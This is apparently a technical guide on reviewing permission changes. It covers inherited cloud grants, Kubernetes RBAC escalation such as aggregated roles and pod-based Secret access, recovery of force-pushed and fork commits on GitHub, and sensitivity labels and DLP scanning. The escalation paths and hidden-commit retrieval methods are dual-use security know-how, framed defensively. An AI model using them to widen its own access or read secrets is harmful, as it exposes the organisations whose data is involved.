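The equivalent Azure permission is `Microsoft.Authorization/roleAssignments/write`. Microsoft's *Assign Azure roles using the Azure portal* lists Role Based Access Control Administrator and User Access Administrator among the roles that include it. By default, its holder can assign any role to any account in the directory, including their own, at their scope and everywhere below it, according to Journey of the Geek's *Azure Authorization*, a personal blog post. The post introduces a feature for limiting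 this power, so the reviewer should check the assignment for limits before assuming its holder can assign any role.

### Moving a project

When someone moves a Google Cloud project to another folder, the project keeps the policies attached to it, but it loses the grants inherited from the old folder and gains those of the new one. If the hospital moved a project with 9 buckets into Research, all 25 analysts could read those buckets, which would add 225 person-bucket pairs if none of the analysts had access before.

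Google Cloud's *Move a project* illustrates the risk with an example of lost access, in which a service account can no longer upload data after a move and a service fails. By the same rule, a move can also add access, but people are less likely to notice because nothing stops working.

Moving a project can also remove protection. The old folder's deny policies no longer cover the project, and neither do its organisation policies, which are rules about how people may configure resources. Suppose the old folder enforced public access prevention, which overrides grants to everyone on the internet, and the new folder does not. Any old grant to allUsers on the project's buckets could take effect again, unless the project or the buckets enforce the setting themselves.

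A request to move a project specifies the project and its new parent, but no role or recipient. Google requires the Project Mover role on the project's current and new parent folders, but does not list `setIamPolicy`, the permission to set policy, among the permissions needed for a move. Somebody who could not give the analysts a role on the project could therefore still give them access by moving it.

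Azure is stricter about moving a subscription between management groups. The user generally needs permission to write role assignments on the subscription and write access to both groups. Azure therefore treats the move as a change to permissions, but the user still has to find out which grants the new parent would add.

### One word in a Kubernetes binding

Kubernetes divides a cluster into *namespaces*, which often belong to different teams or applications. It runs programs in *pods* and stores passwords and keys in objects called *Secrets*. Most permissions come from role-based access control (RBAC), which defines what a role allows separately from who receives it and where it applies.

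A Role contains permissions for one namespace. A ClusterRole belongs to the whole cluster, but its reach depends on the object that connects it to a user, group or service account. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes three combinations:

| Permissions come from | Connected by | Where they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Role | RoleBinding | One namespace |
| ClusterRole | RoleBinding | The namespace of the binding |
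| ClusterRole | ClusterRoleBinding | Every namespace, and resources outside namespaces |

Suppose the hospital's cluster has 30 namespaces and 600 Secrets, 15 of them in a namespace named development. It wants to let 8 developers read those 15. Either of these commands would do so:

```
kubectl create rolebinding read-secrets \
    --clusterrole=secret-reader --group=developers --namespace=development

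kubectl create clusterrolebinding read-secrets \
    --clusterrole=secret-reader --group=developers
```

If none of the developers could read Secrets before, the first command creates 120 new person-Secret pairs and the second creates 4,800. The second also covers any namespace created later. A safeguard has to check the type of binding, because both commands use the same ClusterRole and a check for the word "ClusterRole" alone would treat them alike.

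RBAC has no deny rules, so the hospital could not use one to protect a sensitive namespace from the second command. If the recipient is also a broad category, such as system:authenticated in the Sys:All research, one binding can open the whole cluster to strangers.

### Roles that grow

A Kubernetes role can gain permissions after an administrator has reviewed it. One cause is the asterisk, which a rule can use in place of a list of resource types or actions. It covers future types as well as current ones. If a hospital installs a backup program that adds its own resource type to the cluster, anyone with a fully wildcarded role can use the new type immediately. Google's deny policies can also use wildcards that cover future permissions, but these block access instead of granting it, so they are less likely to expose anything.

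An omitted field can have the same effect as an asterisk. A rule can restrict access to particular objects by naming them in a list called `resourceNames`. If the list is omitted or empty, the rule applies to every object of that type.

*Aggregated* roles grow in a less obvious way, because Kubernetes automatically fills in their permissions from all ClusterRoles that carry a certain label. The standard admin, edit and view roles work this way so that add-ons can extend them to their own resource types.

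The view role leaves out Secrets by default. Suppose 200 employees have view across the hospital's cluster, and someone creates a ClusterRole that allows reading Secrets and has this label:

```
rbac.authorization.k8s.io/aggregate-to-view: "true"
```

Kubernetes would add the permission to the `view` role, and all 200 employees could then read the 600 Secrets. If none of them had access before, a request that creates a role and assigns it to nobody would add 120,000 person-Secret pairs. Installing an add-on can involve such a request, so the reviewer should search the add-on's files for these labels.

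Each time the Kubernetes API server starts, it adds any missing permissions to the default roles and any missing recipients to the default bindings. This can undo an administrator's manual removals, unless they have turned off automatic updates for that role or binding. A new version of Kubernetes can also add permissions to the default roles.

The same role name can mean different things on different clusters. For example, clusters created before version 1.22 let anyone with the edit or admin role change network records called Endpoints, which newer clusters protect. Upgrading an older cluster doesn't remove this permission, so the reviewer should check the role on the cluster itself instead of relying on the documentation.

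### Permissions that lead to others

Some Kubernetes permissions open more than their names suggest. The January 2026 version of Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* describes several:

| Permission | What it also opens |
|---|---|
| List Secrets | Their contents, because the reply includes them |
| Create pods | Secrets and stored data in the namespace, and the permissions of any service account there |
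| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Running commands in every pod on the affected machines |
| Create service account tokens | Acting as an existing service account |
| `impersonate` | The rights of other users |

The `get` permission on `nodes/proxy` is especially easy to mistake for read-only access, because `get` normally means reading. It also lets the holder run commands, and those commands bypass the cluster's audit log.

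Permission to create pods can undo a narrow binding. Suppose the hospital gives the 8 developers the edit role only in the development namespace. Edit lets them read that namespace's 15 Secrets and run pods as any of its service accounts. If one of those accounts belongs to a backup program that can read Secrets in all 30 namespaces, any of the developers can start a pod under that account and read all 600 Secrets. That creates the same 4,800 developer-Secret pairs as the ClusterRoleBinding.

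Kubernetes limits the power to change roles, which makes it safer than Google Cloud in this respect. Someone who can create roles may include only permissions they already have at the same scope, and a similar rule applies to bindings. Two permissions, `escalate` and `bind`, remove these limits. An administrator can restrict `bind` to chosen roles, such as edit and view, but if they leave out the list of role names, the holder can assign any ClusterRole.

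The count should include the Secrets and the service accounts' permissions, because the change itself makes them available. It can leave out access to other systems through the passwords inside the Secrets, because that access depends on those systems and can change without any edit to the cluster. Orca's researchers did use such credentials to get from a cluster into Amazon storage.

### Listing what a role would open

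The basic calculation is the same on all four platforms:

```
new_access(people, role, scope):
    items   = everything within the scope, at every level
    items   = those whose type the role's permissions cover
    before  = person-item pairs that existing grants already allow
    blocked = person-item pairs that a denial or limit prevents
    return (people × items) − before − blocked
```

For a role with several permissions, the reviewer should run it once for each action. The steps differ in detail:

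| Platform | List | Keep | Subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | All folders, projects and resources below the grant | Resource types in the role's permissions | Access from policies on the item and every level above; anything a deny policy or access boundary blocks |
| Azure | All subscriptions, resource groups and resources below the scope | Types in the role's actions; for stored data, its separate *data actions* | Access from roles at the same scope and above, including through nested groups; anything a deny assignment blocks |
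| AWS | Every account that receives the role, and the resources in it | Resources that match the policy's pattern | Existing access; anything an SCP, RCP or other denial blocks |
| Kubernetes | One namespace for a RoleBinding; all namespaces and cluster-level resources for a ClusterRoleBinding | Types in the role as it stands on the cluster | Access from existing bindings and any other authorisation system the cluster uses |

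For the Research folder, a program would list the 14 projects, find their 126 buckets, multiply by 25 analysts and subtract the 27 analyst-bucket pairs that existed before. Google's Policy Analyzer and Policy Simulator can automate parts of this.

A missing permission can make the total too high or too low. If a program can't read the organisation's policy, it may count access that people already have through grants there. Viewing deny policies requires a role such as Deny Reviewer, according to Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources*, and without it the program may count access that those policies block. Both errors make the total too high. Being unable to list a project or its buckets is more dangerous because it makes the total too low. Google's Browser role, for instance, lets an account see the tree of folders and projects but not the resources in a project. A program with only that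 role could find all 14 projects but no buckets, and it should record the buckets as part of the unlisted remainder instead of reporting zero.

Two Google Cloud requests can also mislead a program that computes existing access. `testIamPermissions` returns the permissions of the account that makes the request, so it cannot show what the analysts can do. Unless the program asks for version 3 of the policy format, `getIamPolicy` omits conditions and adds `_withcond_` and a string of characters to the role's name, so a program that searches for the exact name will miss the grant.

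Microsoft's *Get-AzDenyAssignment* describes an Azure command that lists the deny assignments in effect at a scope, including those inherited from higher scopes. The command's `ExpandPrincipalGroups` option adds those that apply to a person through a group.

In Kubernetes, `kubectl auth reconcile --dry-run=client` shows the changes that a file of roles and bindings would make. It would show the developers' new ClusterRoleBinding, but the reviewer would still have to find the 600 Secrets separately. Listing them requires an account that can read them all, because the reply includes their contents. If an agent does the listing, a program should reduce the reply to names and namespaces before the agent sees it. Otherwise, the agent will receive 600 sets of passwords and keys.

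## Making a code repository public

Making a code repository public opens its past versions along with its current files. GitHub and GitLab both use Git, a program that saves a project as a series of *commits*, each recording all the project's files as they were at one moment. A *secret* is a password, key or other string that gives access to another system. Programmers sometimes paste one into a code file to get something working, and it can stay in old commits for years after somebody deletes it from the file.

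Suppose a bus company keeps the 85 files of its journey planner in a private GitHub repository named timetable. It wants to publish the files so that outside developers can build on them. A program scans the 85 files for secrets and finds none.

### What the change publishes

GitHub lists six effects of making a private repository public. Everyone can see the code and the Actions logs, anyone can copy the repository, and GitHub publishes the owner's changes as activity. The repository also loses its stars and watchers, and GitHub turns off its *push rulesets*, which can reject certain uploads. If the bus company relied on such a rule to keep password files out, the rule would stop working when the repository became public, and anyone could see a password file uploaded by mistake.

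The list doesn't mention earlier commits, issues or pull requests. An older page, GitHub's *Changing the visibility of a network*, was more explicit about commits and warned that all of them would be visible to everyone. For timetable, the reviewer should expect the change to open at least this:

| Part of the repository | Amount in timetable | Why a reviewer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Current files | 85 | (the main page shows these) |
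| Commits on the main branch | 1,200 | The main page shows only the latest version of each file |
| Other branches (parallel versions) and tags (named versions) | 340 more commits | The main page opens on one branch |
| Issues (reports of bugs and tasks) and pull requests (proposed changes, with discussion) | 410 | Their text is outside the code |
| Workflow runs in Actions, with their logs | 900 | A scan of the code doesn't cover them |

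GitHub's website makes users click "I have read and understand these effects" before they make a repository public. An agent that uses GitHub's API can make the change without seeing that screen. GitHub then records a PublicEvent with an empty payload, so the record doesn't show what the change opened.

Companies with a GitHub enterprise account can also make a repository "internal", which gives every member of the enterprise read access. This exposes the repository's old commits too, but to a smaller audience than making it public would.

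### Why a deleted secret stays readable

Git stores a project as objects. A *blob* holds the contents of one file, a *tree* lists the files in a folder, and a commit points to one tree and to its parent, the commit before it. Git names each object with a *hash*, a string of 40 characters that it computes from the object's contents. Any change to the contents produces a different hash, so Git always adds a new object rather than editing an old one.

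A branch is only a *reference*, a name that points to its latest commit. Suppose commit B in timetable added a database password. The programmer could delete the password in a new commit, C, or use a *force-push*, which makes GitHub's copy of the branch point somewhere else:

```
new commit:    main → C → B → A      B is still C's parent
force-push:    main → A              nothing points to B, but B still exists
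```

After a new commit, anyone who can read the repository can step back from C to B and read the password. A force-push hides B better. According to *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them*, by the security company Neodyme, people who download the repository in the normal way don't receive the hidden commit, but GitHub still has it and shows it to anyone who puts its hash in a web address.

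Brizinov, in *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets*, showed that a commit can stay on GitHub after a force-push removes it from its branch. He committed a file containing an invented password, force-pushed over the commit and downloaded the repository again. The new copy had no trace of the password, but he could still open the old commit on GitHub's website. He also found a commit that GitHub still kept ten years after a force-push had removed it. He guesses that GitHub keeps such commits to support pull requests and copies of repositories.

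GitHub accepts a shortened hash of as few as four characters if only one object matches, so a stranger doesn't have to guess all 40, which would be infeasible. Each character has 16 possible values, which makes 65,536 four-character combinations. GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* estimates that trying them all takes about half a day per repository. This is consistent with the limit Brizinov gives for signed-in users of one GitHub interface, 5,000 requests an hour, at which it would take about 13 hours.

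### Forks and their shared store

A *fork* is a copy of a GitHub repository that someone makes to work on separately. It has its own settings and branches, but hikari.noyu.me's *GitHub private repo access control can be circumvented in certain cases* (2020) explains that GitHub copies only the references and keeps the commits of the original and all its forks in one shared store. A commit to one fork is therefore available through every other repository in the group, which GitHub calls a *network*.

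People had reported this behaviour to GitHub by 2018, but it became widely known in 2024 through Truffle Security, which makes the secret scanner TruffleHog. Leon, a researcher at the company, described three cases in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*.

If someone forks a public repository, commits something to the fork and then deletes the fork, the commit is still available through the original repository. Leon's team looked at three often-forked repositories from one large AI company and found 40 working API keys (passwords that programs use) in deleted forks. The forks' owners had apparently put their own keys into example files and deleted the forks when they finished, presumably thinking that this deleted the keys.

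In the second case, the owner of a public repository deletes it after somebody else has forked it. GitHub makes one of the forks the new head of the network, and every commit from the deleted repository is available through that fork, even those the fork never received. Leon had just told a large technology company that it had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account, which had wide access to the company's code. The company deleted the repository at once, but he could still read the key through a fork.

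In the third case, which matters most to the bus company, an organisation plans to publish a private repository. It makes a private fork for features it wants to keep to itself, adds code there, and later makes the original public. Anyone can then use the public repository to read commits made in the fork before the original became public. Later commits to the fork stay private because GitHub splits the network of linked repositories in two at that point.

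Leon reported the findings to GitHub and concluded that it had designed repositories to work this way. He credits GitHub with documenting the behaviour openly, but objects that most users see the separation of private and public repositories as a security boundary and would never guess that a private fork's commits could become public. The mechanism isn't in dispute, but the 40 keys don't show how common the problem is, because they came from three repositories that Leon chose because people fork them often.

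### What has changed since 2024

According to GitHub's current documentation, *Forks*, repositories in a fork network still share Git data, and commits in one repository can be accessible from others in the network and can remain accessible after someone deletes the fork. At the security conference Black Hat Europe, McCarthy (2025) still listed recovering deleted commits through forks as a technique for investigating attacks.

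The third case is less certain. GitHub now states that when a private repository becomes public, its private forks "stay private but disconnect into separate private networks". This statement doesn't cover commits that people made in the forks earlier, but the older page included a warning that those commits would become visible to everyone. GitHub may have changed the behaviour or only the wording, so the reviewer should assume that the old warning still applies. The reviewer can test this by making a private repository with harmless contents, forking it, committing something to the fork, publishing the original, and trying to open the commit through the original without signing in.

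GitHub has made hashes a little harder to find. It publishes a feed of events for every public repository, including each *push*, or upload of commits. Neodyme found that the feed exposed the hashes of commits that a force-push had hidden, so nobody had to guess them. After a repository became public, the feed even included pushes made while the repository was private.

GitHub has since shortened the feed from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2025, and GitHub (2025) announced that push events would stop listing individual commits from 7 October of that year. But a push event still includes two hashes, `before` and `head`, which identify the latest commit on the branch before and after the push. After a force-push, `before` is the hash of the hidden commit. If the push overwrote several commits, a stranger can start from that one and find the others by following each commit to its parent.

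The bus company could stop all pushes and wait more than 30 days before publishing, so that the old events drop out of the feed. People could still guess short hashes. The wait wouldn't help for repositories that are already public, because GH Archive, an independent project, has been saving public events for more than a decade. Brizinov used it to check force-pushes since 2020 and found thousands of secrets that still worked. One gave him administrator access to every repository of Istio, a widely used networking project.

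GitLab has had less scrutiny. Publishing a project there also opens its commit history, because Git stores commits the same way. Leon says that some of the problems he found exist on other platforms but doesn't say which. Ayrey and Leon mention GitLab in explaining that TruffleHog can now find secrets in deleted branches. Neither statement shows whether a private fork's commits become readable when someone publishes the original, so a GitLab user would need to run the same test to find out.

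### How often repositories contain secrets

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of internal repositories contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The company suggests that programmers are less careful in repositories they don't expect outsiders to see. It also counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before.

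These counts come from GitGuardian, which sells tools that find secrets and doesn't explain how it chose the internal repositories. If they were mostly large company projects with years of history, there would have been many more chances for someone to commit a secret than in a typical public repository, which may be somebody's weekend project. In that case, the higher figure would be more relevant to the bus company, whose repository is also an old company project.

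Secrets also turn up outside code. GitGuardian found that 28% of incidents came only from tools like Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while fixing urgent problems. It gives no separate figure for GitHub issues, but people use them in much the same way.

### Checking timetable before publication

The reviewer should first ask everyone to stop pushing, since a new commit could add something after the scan. The next step is to download the whole history. A normal download leaves out the references that GitHub keeps for pull requests, and Brizinov gives a command that fetches them too:

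```
git -c "remote.origin.fetch=+refs/*:refs/remotes/origin/*" fetch origin
```

A secret scanner can then check every commit in that copy. Issue text, pull request text and workflow logs need separate scans because they aren't part of the Git history.

Finding hidden commits requires another tool, such as the one Leon introduced in *TruffleHog now finds all Deleted & Private Commits on GitHub*. It tries short hashes and scans the commits it finds for secrets. This takes from 20 minutes to several hours. The tool also saves a list of the hidden commits, so a person can check them for other confidential material. Leon released it as an early version, so the reviewer should first try it on a repository with a known hidden commit.

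The tool can miss commits because GitHub returns nothing when two objects share the same short hash. If there are n objects and the tool tries hashes of k characters, the expected number that share theirs with another object is about

```
n × (1 − e^(−n / 16^k))
```

Suppose timetable and its forks together have 9,000 objects, including blobs and trees. With four characters, about 1,150 of them would share a short hash, and any commits among those would stay hidden. With six characters, the number falls to about 5. The tool uses a similar estimate to choose a length, but never goes beyond six because the search would take too long.

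The reviewer also has to inspect the forks. GitHub says that the owners of a repository can read all the forks in its network. The list of current forks can be incomplete, because GitHub deletes a person's private forks when that person loses access to the original, but the forks' commits can stay in the shared store. For example, the bus company might have one private fork with 40 commits for a fare system that it hasn't announced, while another fork, with 20 commits, no longer appears in the list because it belonged to a contractor who left last year.

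The full check of timetable gives this result:

| Place scanned | Amount | Different secrets found |
|---|---|---|
| Current files | 85 files | 0 |
| Main branch history | 1,200 commits | 3 |
| Other branches and tags | 340 commits | 1 |
| Issues and pull requests | 410 | 1 |
| Workflow logs | 900 runs | 1 |
| Commits hidden by force-pushes | 25 commits | 1 |
| Private forks, including the deleted one | 60 commits | 2 |

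The current files in the timetable repository contained no secrets, but making the repository public could expose nine. A scan of only the main branch's history would have found three of them.

The bus company should now revoke all nine secrets so that the systems they belong to stop accepting them. This includes any secret that the scanner couldn't confirm works. GitGuardian calculates that a company that deals only with confirmed secrets would miss 46% of the critical ones, because many systems offer no automatic way to check whether a secret works.

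Revoking a secret can be hard because the same password may be in build systems, other repositories and a supplier's settings, and the bus company has to replace it in each place before the old one stops working. GitGuardian gives this as the reason 64% of the secrets it had confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. If the company cannot yet revoke one of its nine secrets, it should postpone making the repository public.

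### Changing visibility or starting a new repository

If revoked secrets were the only problem, the bus company could make the timetable repository public, because the nine passwords strangers would find in it no longer work. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* similarly notes that revoking a secret may be enough, without changing the history.

But suppose an old commit also contains a spreadsheet with the names and complaints of 4,000 passengers, which somebody deleted from the current files two years ago. Unlike a leaked credential, those names can't be revoked once they're public. The 40 commits for the unannounced fare system raise the same problem, and deleting the fork wouldn't reliably remove them from the shared store.

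| Choice | What strangers might still read | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the secrets and change the visibility | The passenger list and the fare system | Little work, but the company can't undo the disclosure |
| Rewrite the history, then change the visibility | Anything the rewrite missed, and commits from forks until GitHub removes them | New hashes, damaged pull requests and work for every colleague |
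| Publish a new repository with only the current files | The 85 files | No public history, and two repositories to maintain |

Rewriting means using git-filter-repo to remove a file from every commit and then force-pushing the result. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* found that owners of public repositories repeatedly rewrote history to remove secrets. According to GitHub's guide, this has many side effects. The rewritten commits and all later ones get new hashes, which breaks any tool that relies on the old hashes, and closed pull requests may no longer show what they changed. A colleague with an old copy can also bring the passenger list back with an ordinary pull and push.

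Even after all that, the old commits stay on GitHub's servers until its support staff remove them. They remove only sensitive data, and only if revoking credentials wouldn't solve the problem and no fork still refers to the data. The passenger list would probably qualify, so Leon's claim that such data stays available forever is a little too strong. But the bus company would depend on GitHub to remove the old commits before the repository is made public.

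A new repository avoids the shared store altogether. BeyondMachines' *GitHub deleted data is not really deleted* (2024), a security advisory, recommends making it from scratch with a manual copy of the code, because a fork would belong to the old network. Copying the whole project folder isn't safe either, since the folder normally contains a hidden `.git` directory with the full history. These commands export only the current files and start a new history with one commit:

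```
mkdir ../timetable-public
git archive main | tar -x -C ../timetable-public
cd ../timetable-public
git init
git add .
git commit -m "First public version"
```

The bus company can push this commit to an empty private repository on GitHub, scan the repository once more, and then make it public. This is the best choice for timetable because the outside developers need the journey planner but don't need its commit history.

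Leaving out the history makes the code harder for outside developers to maintain, because they can't see who wrote a line or why somebody changed it. Earlier contributors also lose the public credit that the history gave them, and the 410 issues and pull requests stay in the old repository. Losing stars and watchers is hardly a drawback, since changing the old repository's visibility would erase those too. If outsiders need the history, the company could push a rewritten version of it to a new repository. That would leave behind the old forks and hidden commits, but the rewrite would have to remove everything sensitive.

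If the bus company keeps developing the planner in private, someone must export the files of each new version to the public repository and scan them again. If a programmer instead pushes a branch from the old copy of timetable, Git will upload all the earlier commits the branch depends on, including the one with the passenger list.

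## Checking what the newly opened items contain

Passwords and keys have recognisable patterns, so a program can search a repository for them. An ordinary folder is harder to check because almost any kind of document in it could be sensitive.

Suppose a housing association keeps 40,000 files in a SharePoint folder named Homes and wants to give read access to 120 employees who do repairs. If none of them can open the files now, the change creates 4.8 million person-file pairs. Most of the files are gas certificates and pictures of boilers, but 200 are doctors' letters from tenants who asked for a ground-floor flat, and nobody remembers they are there. The 24,000 pairs involving those letters matter far more than all the others, but the total counts every pair equally.

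The reviewer can look for such files in two passes. In the metadata pass, the reviewer checks what the platform records about each file, such as its name, type, owner and label. This takes little work because it doesn't involve opening the files. In the content pass, the reviewer reads the files themselves.

### What metadata can show

A name like "GP letter, flat 14" is enough to identify one of the letters, but the next may have a name generated by an office scanner, such as "scan0417.pdf". Some file types, such as mailbox exports and database backups, are worth checking whatever their names. A file's owner can also show that it is out of place, since a file from the personnel department probably doesn't belong in a folder about repairs. Files whose permission lists have had people removed are worth checking too, because whoever removed them probably had a reason.

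The most direct evidence is a *sensitivity label*, a classification such as "Confidential" attached to a file or container. According to Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels*, a file can have one label from its organisation. A person can choose the label, a default setting can supply it, or a rule can apply it after finding certain content. The label is stored as readable text in the file's metadata, so other companies' programs can read it.

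Some labels only classify a file or add a visible marking such as a watermark. Others encrypt it and specify who may open it. The name doesn't show which kind it is:

| Label | What a repair worker could do after the change |
|---|---|
| "Confidential" on a file, with a watermark only | Read it |
| "Confidential" on a file, with encryption that admits all staff | Read it |
| "Confidential" on a file, with encryption that admits only the lettings team | Reach the file but not read its contents |
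| "Confidential" on the whole site | Read any file that has no encryption of its own |

A file can have a label but no watermark. Microsoft's *Explore what sensitivity labels can do* explains that programs outside Office can apply a label, including its encryption, without adding the visible marking. The label's current settings may also differ from the file's protection, because editing a label doesn't update files that already have it. If the association added encryption to "Confidential" last month, the reviewer should check whether a file labeled before then is encrypted.

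A site label controls the site's privacy, guest access and external sharing. Microsoft's *Use sensitivity labels to protect collaborative workspaces (groups and sites)* states that files in the site do not inherit the label or its encryption. Applying a label can also open a site to more people, because the label's privacy setting replaces the site's own and is Public by default, which gives the whole organisation access. An agent told to label every unlabelled site could therefore make a private site public by choosing the wrong label.

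Google Drive has *classification labels*, which Google's *Get started as a classification labels admin* describes as metadata for organising files and applying policies to them. People can put them on files but not on folders or shared drives, so a Drive folder has no label to check. Google's *Apply classification labels to Drive files automatically with DLP rules* describes three automatic methods:

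| Method | What determines the label | What it overwrites |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The owner's department or group, regardless of content | Neither of the other two |
| AI classification | A model trained on the organisation's own examples, at least 100 for each option | Default labels |
| Content rule | Words, patterns or file types | Default and AI labels |

A content rule replaces a default label even if the new label is less restrictive. For example, a rule that marks files containing phone numbers as "Internal" could overwrite "Confidential" on a personnel file. Google also lets administrators give its Gemini model written instructions instead of training a model.

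### Files with no label

If nobody has labelled the 40,000 files in Homes, a search for "Confidential" finds nothing, just as it would if they were all harmless. A safeguard that blocks a change only when it finds a restrictive label would allow this change. The safeguard should record the files as unclassified.

Labels are often missing for ordinary reasons. Drive's default labels apply to new files and files that change owner, so old archives may have none. *What's new in Security, Compliance & Insights in SharePoint Online* (Mustafi and Bhasin, 2026), a presentation by two Microsoft product managers, lists sites and files without labels among the common causes of oversharing through Copilot. In April, labels for video files were still in private preview, and OneNote didn't support automatic labelling.

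Requiring everyone to choose a label also solves only part of the problem. Microsoft warns that mandatory and default labels can be inaccurate if staff have no training, and reports that labels work noticeably less well when users have more than five main ones to choose from. If staff click "General" just to save a document, the reviewer learns very little from that label.

Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails from Cowork* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a control to keep unlabelled sensitive files out of answers from Cowork, one of its AI products. Release is expected in January 2027. The control would cover files that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive, so Cowork could presumably still use a sensitive file that has not been scanned.

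### Whether a rule acts before sharing

*Data loss prevention* (DLP) software searches for sensitive content and applies an organisation's rules to what it finds. In Google Drive, a rule can block or warn about external sharing, restrict downloading and copying, apply a label or simply log the event. According to Google's *DLP for Drive FAQ*, changing a file triggers a scan, but sharing it doesn't trigger an alert. A rule can therefore block sharing only if a scan has already found sensitive content in the file. After an administrator adds a rule, scanning the existing files can take a day or longer.

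SharePoint has a similar gap. Microsoft's *Prevent guest access to files while DLP rules are applied* warns that guests may open a new file before DLP has finished checking it. Administrators can turn on a setting that keeps guests out until then, but it doesn't cover changes to existing files. Administrators can also block particular outside people or domains from sensitive files, following a rollout that ended in July 2026, according to Microsoft (2026).

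None of this would protect the tenants' letters from the repair workers, because those workers are employees. Drive's sharing blocks apply only to external sharing, and SharePoint's delay applies only to guests. The reviewer therefore has to run the scan before the change and act on the results.

On Drive, an administrator can do this with an audit-only rule, which logs matches in existing files without blocking anything. Google sends at most 50 alerts per rule per day, so someone who counted alert emails instead of log entries could report 50 matches when there were 578. For SharePoint, Mustafi and Bhasin describe a preview report that counts the files on each site that match sensitive patterns, such as credit card numbers. The report shows which sites need attention first, but someone reviewing a single folder needs the names of the files. Ke and Minasyan describe Microsoft's data risk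 assessments as producing a list of potentially overshared items, which is closer to what that reviewer needs.

### When Copilot ignored the labels

DLP rules can also stop Copilot from using labelled files and emails, which a label alone may not do. In *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, Bertram (2026) advises administrators to check which usage rights a label grants and whether a DLP rule covers Copilot, because they can't tell either from the name "Highly Confidential".

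In early 2026, such a rule failed even where administrators had set it up correctly. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers noticed on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential from people's Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite policies that excluded them. Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. The site's author then tested Copilot with a labelled email about an invented project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content, so even a working rule can reveal that a confidential email exists.

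Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). This is plausible, because the emails were in the mailboxes of the people who wrote them. A notice about the fault also appeared on the support dashboard of England's National Health Service. The NHS said that only their authors could access the emails and that no patient data had been exposed, according to the BBC, as cited in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026).

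A similar fault would do more harm in Homes. If the association gave the repair workers access to the whole folder and relied on labels and a Copilot rule to hide the doctors' letters, the letters could be exposed to 120 people if the rule failed. Withholding permission to open the letters would protect them even then.

### Reading the contents

The simplest content scan looks for patterns. A UK National Insurance number, for example, is two letters, six digits and a final letter. Google's predefined detectors use patterns like this, along with other details of the content, to estimate how likely a match is to be real. Google does not guarantee that they catch everything. Patterns work for identity and bank card numbers, but they can miss a doctor's description of a tenant's illness, which need not follow any fixed wording.

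A trained classifier learns from examples people have already sorted. It can recognise a doctor's letter even if the letter contains no particular number, but it may do worse on files unlike its examples. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), which tests language models on government records, describes earlier classifiers whose performance varied depending on which office or reviewer the training records came from.

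Language models can follow a written description of what counts as sensitive, and researchers have begun to test how well they do:

- *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) compares people's ratings of how private a text is with those of several models, on a five-point scale that starts at "harmless".
- *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) has a large model rate many texts on that scale, then trains smaller classifiers on its ratings. The texts are all in English.
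- *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) trains a model to sort files into 51 subcategories, which cover passwords, medical data and safe documents among others. It reports that this training improved the model's classification.

These tests don't establish how many of the doctors' letters a model would find. The privacy scale also measures only one kind of sensitivity, so a plan to sell three blocks of flats might score as harmless because it names nobody. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* discusses an earlier test in which a language model did no better than older methods, although reviewers found its explanations helpful. Explanations would help here too, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm faster if the model quotes the sentence that caused it.

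Checking the files with a model that another company runs can itself expose them. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* points out that sending documents to a cloud service creates the same exposure that data loss prevention (DLP) is meant to prevent, so its system runs locally. If an agent reads all 40,000 files to decide whether they are safe to share, the company that runs its model may receive the 200 letters before any repair worker does.

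### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer without a scanner might open 300 files chosen at random and find nothing sensitive. In a folder of N files with K sensitive ones, the chance that a random sample of n files misses all of them is about

```
(1 − n/N)^K
```

If 400 of 40,000 files are sensitive, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A sample with no sensitive files therefore lets the reviewer say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the files (400) are sensitive. Homes has 200 sensitive files, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 22% of the time.

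Finding rare files takes a much larger sample. If only one of the 40,000 files were sensitive, the reviewer would have to open 38,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The sample also has to be random, because the first 300 files in the list may all come from one subfolder and so show little about the rest. Sampling is still worth an hour when sensitive files may be common. If a tenth of the files were sensitive, a random sample of just 30 would include at least one sensitive file about 96% of the time.

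### What a classifier finds

Suppose the association uses a classifier with 90% *recall*, which means that it flags 90% of the sensitive files. It also flags 1% of the harmless ones by mistake. For Homes, the expected result is

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 398 | 39,402 | 39,800 |
| Total | 578 | 39,422 | 40,000 |

Fewer than a third of the alarms are real. The classifier correctly clears 99% of the harmless files, but there are so many of them that the other 1% account for most of the alarms. The scan is still very useful because it leaves far fewer files to check. At one minute per file, a person could check the 578 flagged files in under ten hours, while all 40,000 would take about 667 hours.

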